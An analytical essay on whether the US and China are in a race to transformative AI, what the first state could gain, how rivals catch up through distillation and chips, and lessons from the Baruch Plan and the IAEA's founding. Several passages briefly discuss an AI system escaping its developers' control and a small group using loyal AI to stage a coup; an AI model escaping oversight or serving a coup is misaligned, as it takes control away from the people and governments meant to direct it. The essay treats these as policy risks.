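All of these models assume at least two competitors who want to win, and some researchers doubt that China is one. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

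Abraham and colleagues rely mostly on the absence of signs of a race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China does not publicly talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They doubt that even the United States has raced consistently, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. They also mention signs that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. That would still be a contest, but skipping safety tests to finish a few weeks earlier would bring little benefit.

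There is some evidence that China is racing. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. A company's plan is not government policy, but much of the evidence that the United States is racing also comes from companies' ambitions. A secret state project would also leave few public traces. The absence of visible racing by Beijing is therefore moderately good evidence that it is not racing now, but weak evidence about what it would do if it thought an American breakthrough was close.

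China has also publicly acknowledged the danger. At the first AI safety summit, in November 2023, it was one of 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, which, as Roussel and colleagues note, raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems. The declaration listed "unintended issues of control" among the sources of risk. Signing required little of China, but it suggests that at least some of the leadership takes the danger seriously, which a stag hunt requires. It does not prove that China is holding back, because a government can fear losing control and still race if it fears its rival more, as in Katzke and Futerman's example.

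A race can also start when only one side believes there is one. During the Second World War, fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American project. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, privately urged the government to delay for more calculations. The project's scientists showed that this was very improbable, but some of them remained uneasy until the first test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, was later quoted as saying that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" had he known that the Germans would fail.

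In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that there was a "missile gap", with the Soviet Union far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Satellite photographs later helped to show that the United States was ahead, but the Kennedy administration kept expanding its missile force, and the Soviet Union later built up its own. Rendall and colleagues fear that China could similarly start to race in AI because Americans insist that it is already racing.

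## What the first state to build transformative AI could gain

How much a state should be willing to risk in a race depends on what the winner gets. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme prize, a decisive strategic advantage, as a lead big enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). Bostrom thought that whether the leader gained this advantage would depend on how long its head start was compared with how quickly AI advanced. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, a head start of a few months could be decisive. If it took decades, several rivals would probably make the transition together.

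### Military superiority

A state with much better AI might design weapons faster, break into its rivals' networks and field large numbers of cheap autonomous drones. That could be enough to coerce a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. But to dictate terms to a nuclear power, the leading state would have to destroy that country's weapons before it could launch them, or intercept almost all of them after launch.

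In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI would make neither possible. The attacker could never rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could deploy decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or find other means of delivery. This argument is strongest for the AI of the next few years. Nobody can rule out that a vastly more capable system would find a way round such defences, but a government that relied on one would be risking its own cities on a plan it had never tested. The usual precedent for a lead of this kind is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949.

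### AI that speeds up AI research

A small lead could become a large one if AI does much of the work of improving AI. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this.

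Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about whether it will. Compounding requires that better models do more research work, that the extra work produce more progress even without more chips, and that this progress lead to still better models. Davidson thinks the evidence for the first step is now much stronger. A doubling of speed also rules out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the process almost immediately, but the shortage could still slow it down later.

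If the leader worked at double speed for a year while its rival did not speed up, a six-month lead would grow to the equivalent of 18 months of ordinary progress. But the rival would presumably speed up too once its own models were good enough. If it followed the same path six months later, the lead would stay at six months, although the difference in ability would grow. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to cyclists reaching a downhill stretch, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. The leader would then have only six months to use its large advantage.

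### What six months is worth

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, gives a rough idea of the size of such a gap. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, published in 2025, was about seven months.

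If the time horizon doubles every d months, a lead of L months multiplies it by 2^(L/d).

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10.1 times | 3.3 times |

The best public models that Kinniment and colleagues tested reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. A rival six months behind would have a model with a horizon of about 15 hours at the slower pace of progress, and about eight and a half hours at the faster pace. The same delay therefore leaves a state further behind when progress is faster, which is one reason a government might become less willing to pause as AI improves.

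These factors do not measure power, or even general ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

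The tasks also favour work that a computer can mark. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, adds that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. A model's time horizon also does not show how many copies its owner has the chips to run, so a state with a slightly worse model and ten times the compute might get more done than its rival. Nor does it show whether an army could use the model.

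### Growth that outpaces everyone else's

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined whether a country could gain a decisive advantage without threatening anyone. If two economies both grow exponentially at 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. AGI might change this by letting a country turn output into more workers, in the form of AI systems and robots, which would produce more output. The growth rate would rise with the size of the economy, so the largest economy would grow fastest.

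Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose two separate blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, and the larger one initially grows at 5% a year.

| Year | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
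| 19.8 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation predicts infinite output in year 20, so it must stop being accurate before then, but it shows how a modest lead could turn into dominance.

Trade makes this harder for any single country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc would therefore need to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, and notes that the United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off the rest of the world would hurt the economy at first, since no country can make advanced chips alone, but a government might accept a short recession in return for permanent dominance.

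Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow everyone else, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The objection it takes most seriously is that other countries could copy each new technology instead of having to discover it themselves. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. If American AI taught German workers to build robots in German factories, many of the robots would be in Germany.

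The growth is also uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave a 14% chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they thought could raise growth considerably. They considered moderate progress the most likely, at 47%.

### Standards that others adopt because they depend on the leader

Foreign companies and governments that build services on a leader's chips and models have to follow its technical rules and conditions of sale. They also risk losing access, as happened when the American directive of 2026 made Anthropic suspend two models. That threat gives the leader influence as long as customers have no good alternative, but it also encourages them to look for one. A free Chinese model a few months behind may be good enough for most purposes.

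This route conflicts with the economic one because a state needs to spread its technology to set standards, but would have to keep it at home to outgrow the rest of the world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and sets out the Trump administration's aim of "global dominance through technology exports". Exports would probably help American companies and standards, but would also help other countries catch up.

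### How rivals catch up

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this on an "industrial scale".

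The accusation appears in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies say the companies took billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say the companies got round regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations", probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique but describe it as the core of these companies' strategy. They advised American developers to subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers.

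At least one detail in the advisory cannot be right as written. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August. This error does not disprove the broader accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the details.

China had already answered similar charges in July, when its commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). In talks that month, Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique, as Reuters reported in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people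 familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had also used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use. A developer could prevent it by keeping its best model secret, but would lose the sales and influence it could bring. Spies might still steal the weights, and even an announcement can help competitors. Forethought notes that OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce by publishing a graph showing that the model did better when it had more compute to work through a problem. Companies that publish a model's weights let anyone copy it.

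Rivals also benefit from falling costs. If better chips and methods cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years. The leader could still be ahead by then, but many more states could afford the model that had once looked decisive.

### Using chips to hold a lead

The United States tries to slow this process by restricting access to chips. Its earlier rules dealt mainly with shipments, which left Chinese companies free to rent American chips in other countries' data centres. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from getting round the restrictions in this way (BIS, 2026).

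According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers have needed a licence since 19 November to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a parent company there. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, and operators must count linked data centres together. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. To prevent diversion, BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies there.

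The threshold is low for frontier training, so the rule could considerably harm Chinese developers if BIS can enforce it. Smuggling would weaken it, and so would distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers and needs fewer chips as a result. A Chinese company would still need chips for that training and to run the model for customers. The controls can therefore delay China but are unlikely to stop it.

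### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up might try to stop the leader instead. This is the central idea of *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while another built a system that could dominate it or escape control. A threatened rival would begin with espionage, then use hackers or insiders to sabotage the model's training. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or bomb the data centres.

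Because each state could sabotage the others' AI projects, none could expect to complete a bid for dominance without interference. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To make it safer, it recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, keep data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing. If it is right, no state can win the race alone, and states will have to bargain over the rules.

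The comparison with nuclear weapons is weak in an important respect. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, but a state would have to sabotage a rival's AI project before the dangerous system existed, using uncertain intelligence about the rival's research. A large data centre is easy to see, but the decisive step might be an algorithm or a week of automated research inside it. If progress became very fast, the leader might finish before its rival had decided what to do.

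Sabotage may also only delay a project. The leader could repair the damage, spread its work over many sites and move some of them underground. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller writes that a state might avert such attacks by protecting and hiding its facilities, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurance such as transparency or shared technology. He notes that threats work poorly against an attacker nobody can identify. That makes covert sabotage more tempting, but an open strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war.

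If AI cannot overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival has less reason to risk a war to stop someone from building it, which is also in tension with Fearon's argument. Mueller replies that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thought its nuclear forces were about to become useless might still attack. For this reason, Kreps expects the long period of uncertainty before AGI to be especially dangerous, and suggests that a faster and more open race might be more stable. A faster race, however, would give developers less time to test their systems.

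The threat of sabotage seems more likely to make a bid for dominance slow and expensive than to prevent it reliably. It could still help diplomacy, since a leading state that expects sabotage has more to gain from an agreement.

### A winner that loses control

All of these gains require the AI to do what the state wants. A government that built the first system but lost control of it would have no power to set rules for other states, and perhaps not for its own citizens either. So even a government that cares only about writing the rules can have reason to be cautious.

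Suppose a state that hurries has a 60% chance of finishing first and, if it does, a 20% chance of losing control of its system. Its chance of finishing first with a system it controls is then 48%. If more testing reduced the risk of losing control to 5% and the chance of finishing first to 52%, that 48% would rise slightly, to 49.4%. The chance of finishing first and then losing control would fall from 12% to 2.6%. On these invented figures, testing is worth it as long as it lowers the state's chance of finishing first by less than about 9.5 percentage points.

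A state with a comfortable lead can more easily pause to make its system safer, but its lead shrinks during the pause. If a state six months ahead stopped for four months while its rival carried on, its advantage on METR's measure would fall from a factor of 3.2 to about 1.5.

Even a system that obeys its operators might not obey the government. Forethought warns that a small group with loyal AI systems could stage a coup. It also considers it plausible, though less likely, that a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. That company's home country would then have won the race without gaining the power to set the rules.

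## The American atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country to have one until the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. During those four years, the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and eventually to give up its bombs, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, which the United States had written. This is the clearest case of a state that developed a technology first and then tried to set the rules for it.

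Officially, the American government did not expect to keep the bomb to itself. In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could have a monopoly on atomic weapons. In December the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers agreed to propose a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly created in January 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write that the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, turned to cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. Their paper, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI.

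### An authority that would own the dangerous work

Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare for the negotiations. Its five consultants, led by the public official David Lilienthal, included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. In March 1946 they completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first considered the obvious scheme, in which governments would promise not to make bombs and international inspectors would check, and concluded unanimously that it would not work.

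The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that inspection alone could not keep governments from building bombs, mainly because producing atomic energy for peaceful purposes and producing it for bombs require much the same steps. A government could run a lawful plant and later divert its output. Inspecting a single diffusion plant, which separates the kind of uranium used in bombs, would take an estimated 300 people. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of the country's scientists, probably including students. Few talented people would want the job, and inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would also have a reason to cheat.

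The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Governments could still have power stations and research reactors under licence. Any government that ran a dangerous plant of its own would be breaking the agreement, so inspectors would no longer need to work out what it intended. The scheme relied on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that an authority controlling uranium would control the first step towards any bomb. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, none would be far ahead.

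The consultants thought that operators could "denature" reactor fuel by adding another form of the same element, which would make the fuel very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists soon criticised the idea, and it never worked as hoped. The activities that the plan left to governments as safe were therefore more dangerous than its designers believed.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to represent the United States on the commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Baruch refused to simply present someone else's report. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the international authority but added punishment. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, the consultants had deliberately avoided discussing punishment so as not to suggest that they mistrusted the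 Soviet Union.

Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He estimated that a government might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. Under the UN Charter, each of five great powers, including the Soviet Union, could veto a punishment in the Security Council. Baruch insisted that no state be allowed to use its veto to protect a violator.

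Baruch also made American disarmament conditional. Acheson's committee had left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Baruch offered to stop making them and to dispose of existing ones only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place. Before that, the authority would survey the world's uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn, having given up very little. But the survey was to cover every country, so it might also have exposed a secret American effort to buy up the world's best uranium.

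### Gromyko's reply

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Gromyko's (1946) *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* would have banned atomic weapons and required governments to destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In a telegram, the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

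In July, Gromyko told the commission's control committee that the Security Council could impose sanctions too, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection (Papers Past, *Atomic Energy*, a contemporary newspaper report). The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, answered that bans alone had failed before. He said thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet all the major states had continued their research and built up large stocks (Papers Past, *Soviet's Proposal*).

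The Soviet Union later made a partial concession on inspection. The historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, drawing on documents from Stalin's files. In October a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where he would still have a veto.

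### Who would go first

By the end of 1946 the American and Soviet governments both said they accepted disarmament and inspection, but they could not agree on which should come first. The table shows the position each country would have been in if the agreement had collapsed partway through.

| Last step completed | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| American order: survey of uranium | Still has its bombs and plants, and knows where Soviet uranium is | Has no bomb and has lost some of its secrecy |
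| American order: authority takes over the plants | Still has its bombs | Has no bomb and has given up its own programme |
| American order: disposal of the bombs | Has no bombs, but knows how to build them | Has no bomb |
| Soviet order: destruction of the bombs, with inspection still to come | Has no bombs, but knows how to build them | May have a secret programme |

In 1946 Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Disclosure was also a military risk for Moscow, because a list of its mines and laboratories would have given American bombers their targets. The sequence the Soviets proposed was no fairer, since the United States would have had to destroy its bombs without knowing whether Soviet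 scientists were building their own.

Smaller steps would have helped only if each side had given up something of similar value every time. That was difficult because the United States would have been trading bombs it could rebuild for Soviet secrets that could not be made secret again. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have revealed enough to reassure the United States without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

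### From the vote to the Soviet test

On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Gromyko objected that the report did not place the control system under the Security Council, that its treatment of the veto amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first. The vote was not binding, and the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. In March 1947 the council asked for another report.

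When the United States proposed suspending the commission's work in 1948, the delegate of Soviet Ukraine told the UN Security Council that this would wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons. That November the assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, according to a US government chronology posted online by the human rights group ICAAD. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September 1949. In 1953 his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, made a narrower offer called Atoms for Peace, which led to the founding of the IAEA.

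### Why the talks failed

Stalin launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, so Baruch's terms cannot have caused it. A government might start such a programme as insurance and still be willing to trade it away, but Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. A memory that old is weak evidence by itself. However, Stalin also opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and any reliable agreement would have needed them.

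The American terms gave him little reason to reconsider. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch and his advisers preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions, because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Relations had already worsened over Iran and eastern Europe, and news of a Soviet spy ring in February had reduced American support for sharing anything.

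The dispute over the veto probably mattered less than the attention it received suggests. Acheson and Wallace both thought the veto had little practical importance, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond, even with war, whatever the Security Council decided. Still, Moscow's wish to keep its veto is understandable, because every member of the commission except the Soviet Union and Poland had voted for the American plan.

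Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think only very different circumstances could have saved the talks, such as equal military power or a Soviet leadership content with junior status. Their study relies mostly on American history, because historians have written much less about Soviet policy, but the documents from Stalin's files support the same conclusion. Soviet determination and the problem of who would go first seem the most important causes, since either could have defeated even a more flexible negotiator's plan. But Baruch offered so little that nobody found out whether Stalin would have refused a fairer deal.

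### What the monopoly bought

The monopoly allowed the United States to write the first serious proposal, win votes for it and reject the Soviet alternative with little immediate disadvantage, but the Soviet Union did not consent to the plan. Even Britain, which voted for it, had restarted its own bomb project and went on to test a weapon in 1952. The rules the United States proposed while it alone had the bomb never came into force, which is strong evidence against the simplest version of the belief that the first state to develop a technology sets the rules for it.

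To dictate terms, Washington would have needed a threat that Moscow found convincing, but it had about seven bombs at the end of 1946, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. One military plan from January 1946 called for 196 bombs, half of them in reserve, to attack 17 Soviet cities. The bases for the attack lacked the pits crews needed to load atomic bombs into aircraft. The Soviet army could also have responded by occupying much of Europe. Officials guarded the size of the stockpile so closely that Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how small it was.

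Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. Several generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to stop the Soviet programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged the United States to threaten war. But the public was tired of fighting, and American planners had little idea where the Soviet plants were.

Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last also made it seem less urgent to attack the Soviet Union or make it a generous offer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules prevented them and others from arguing the point properly.

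### What would differ for AI

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works and found that scholars of AI governance tend to treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. In one of those works, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. An American promise to slow down after China had opened its data centres to inspectors would repeat the Baruch Plan's sequence, and Beijing would probably object for the same reasons Moscow did.

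A lead in AI could be more valuable than the American lead in atomic weapons, however. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little, so the Soviet Union could recover most of what it had lost despite getting the bomb four years later. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau in AI, and a lead could even grow if AI speeds up AI research. There would also be less time to negotiate. The UN commission took more than six months to get from Baruch's speech to an inconclusive vote, and the gap between states in AI could change greatly in that time.

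A state that leads in AI might not be short of weapons either. The United States took years to increase its stockpile from seven atomic bombs to 50, whereas the owner of a trained model can run as many copies as its chips allow. But the small stockpile was only part of what restrained Washington. Although the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb in 1946, its army alone made an attack look likely to bring heavy losses. China and Russia now have nuclear weapons as well, so an AI leader that tried to dictate to them would face a stronger deterrent than Truman did, unless its AI could disable those weapons.

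Private ownership would make an offer like Baruch's harder to carry out. In 1946 the American government controlled the bombs, the plants and the secrets, and could propose handing them to an international authority. A president who wanted to do the same with frontier AI would first have to take control of it from companies. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, cite a count of 51 notable AI models built by firms in 2023 and two built by governments. They also point out that a model that helps scientists design medicines could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, so an authority could not do what the 1946 plan intended, which was to take over the dangerous work and leave the rest to business. Baruch's plan left more of the mining and refining to private companies even though civilian atomic power barely existed. AI companies already have products to sell and investors to repay,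 and would probably demand much more.

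## How the IAEA was founded and how its inspections work

By the early 1950s, neither secrecy nor the United States' offer to put atomic energy under international control had stopped the spread of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, and Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the wartime bomb project, were running a reactor that could make plutonium. American officials and their allies had also concluded that it was too late to check whether either superpower had hidden weapons.

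### A bank for nuclear material

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency. The nuclear powers would give it uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) from their stockpiles. The agency would guard this material and distribute it for peaceful uses such as generating electricity. If both superpowers kept contributing, their stockpiles would eventually be too small for either to defeat the other in a single attack.

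Under the scheme, a country could hand over some material without letting anyone inspect the rest. This avoided the dispute over who should go first, which had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, which the agency commissioned, recounts that Eisenhower presented this as a great virtue. But it also meant that neither superpower had to give up much. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the form used in bombs, and promised to match whatever others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Many members of Congress preferred to supply foreign countries directly so they could choose who received American material, and the bank came to nothing.

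Between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700, and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700. The IAEA did not stop this arms race and, in the form governments eventually agreed on, was not designed to. Its founding treaty, the Statute, let members decide how much nuclear material to offer and did not limit their weapons. Fischer calls the agency "essentially irrelevant to the nuclear arms race" for nearly forty years.

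### Why both superpowers joined

Röhrlich writes that Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology and prevent the spread of weapons, but also to make nuclear development look legitimate despite its risks, turn public attention away from the bomb, and shape the emerging world order. There was also a commercial motive, since American companies were beginning to fear losing foreign markets to the British and Canadians.

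After Congress relaxed its secrecy law in 1954, the two superpowers competed to offer research reactors to friends and developing countries. The United States had signed cooperation agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had signed 26 by 1968. Senator John Pastore warned that if Moscow were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle". The White House now makes a similar case for exporting American AI.

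At first the Soviet Union wanted a ban on nuclear weapons before anything else. Its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, also objected that Atoms for Peace would spread weapons-grade material around the world. Gerard Smith, an American diplomat, recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the United States proposed to keep the material from spreading, the Americans could say only that "ways could be found".

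In May 1954 the United States told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation, and in early 1955 it began negotiating with seven other countries. The Soviet Union joined the talks that July. It wanted political influence and scientific contacts, and it did not want the Americans to dominate civilian nuclear energy worldwide. The prospect of being left out probably helped change its mind. This tactic worked because a nuclear aid agency, unlike a disarmament treaty, could be useful without the Soviet Union.

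The United States and the Soviet Union did not yet agree about inspection, and in the negotiations Moscow gave some support to Indian attempts to weaken it. That changed in the 1960s, as France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and both superpowers came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a threat to themselves. Röhrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* describes them as "competitors and partners" in the agency (quoted in a review of the book by Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, *Roundtable Review 15-24*, 2024). According to Fischer, their cooperation after 1963 kept the worst Cold War quarrels out of the agency's meetings.

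### Who wrote the Statute

Britain produced the first draft of the IAEA's statute in December 1954, and the United States soon responded with its own. The eight countries that worked on the text included Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal, which the United States had invited because they produced uranium. In February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined them, and the group agreed on most of the final wording in eight weeks.

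The United States wrote detailed inspection clauses, modelled on the agreements it was already signing with countries that received its reactors. India opposed extensive inspection. France resented American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb, and objected to safeguards on natural uranium. The American clauses survived, but India secured a phrase limiting the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". This meant that a country that asked the agency for a reactor had to let inspectors check that reactor, but not the rest of its nuclear programme. Members that requested no assistance were not subject to inspection and only had to pay their dues.

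All 82 states at the conference on the IAEA's Statute supported the text, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956, according to *Atoms for Peace*, an article in the Michigan Law Review. The IAEA dates its official founding to 29 July 1957, when Eisenhower ratified the Statute.

The United States won far more agreement in 1957 than in 1946, when it alone had the bomb. By 1957 it had lost that monopoly, but it had fuel and reactors that other countries wanted, and it asked for much less in return. This is evidence that a leading state can shape rules by supplying a technology. The Soviet Union, Britain and India also helped write the IAEA's Statute, so the case is poor evidence that the first state to develop a technology sets the rules for it.

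The countries with the most advanced nuclear industries gained a lasting advantage. The agency's main decision-making body, the Board of Governors, now has 35 members. Under the Statute of the IAEA, the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" receive seats without being elected. India devised the original version of this formula, which also reserved a seat for the leading country in each region that the top group did not cover. This secured India a seat. Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto.

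### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its two classes of state

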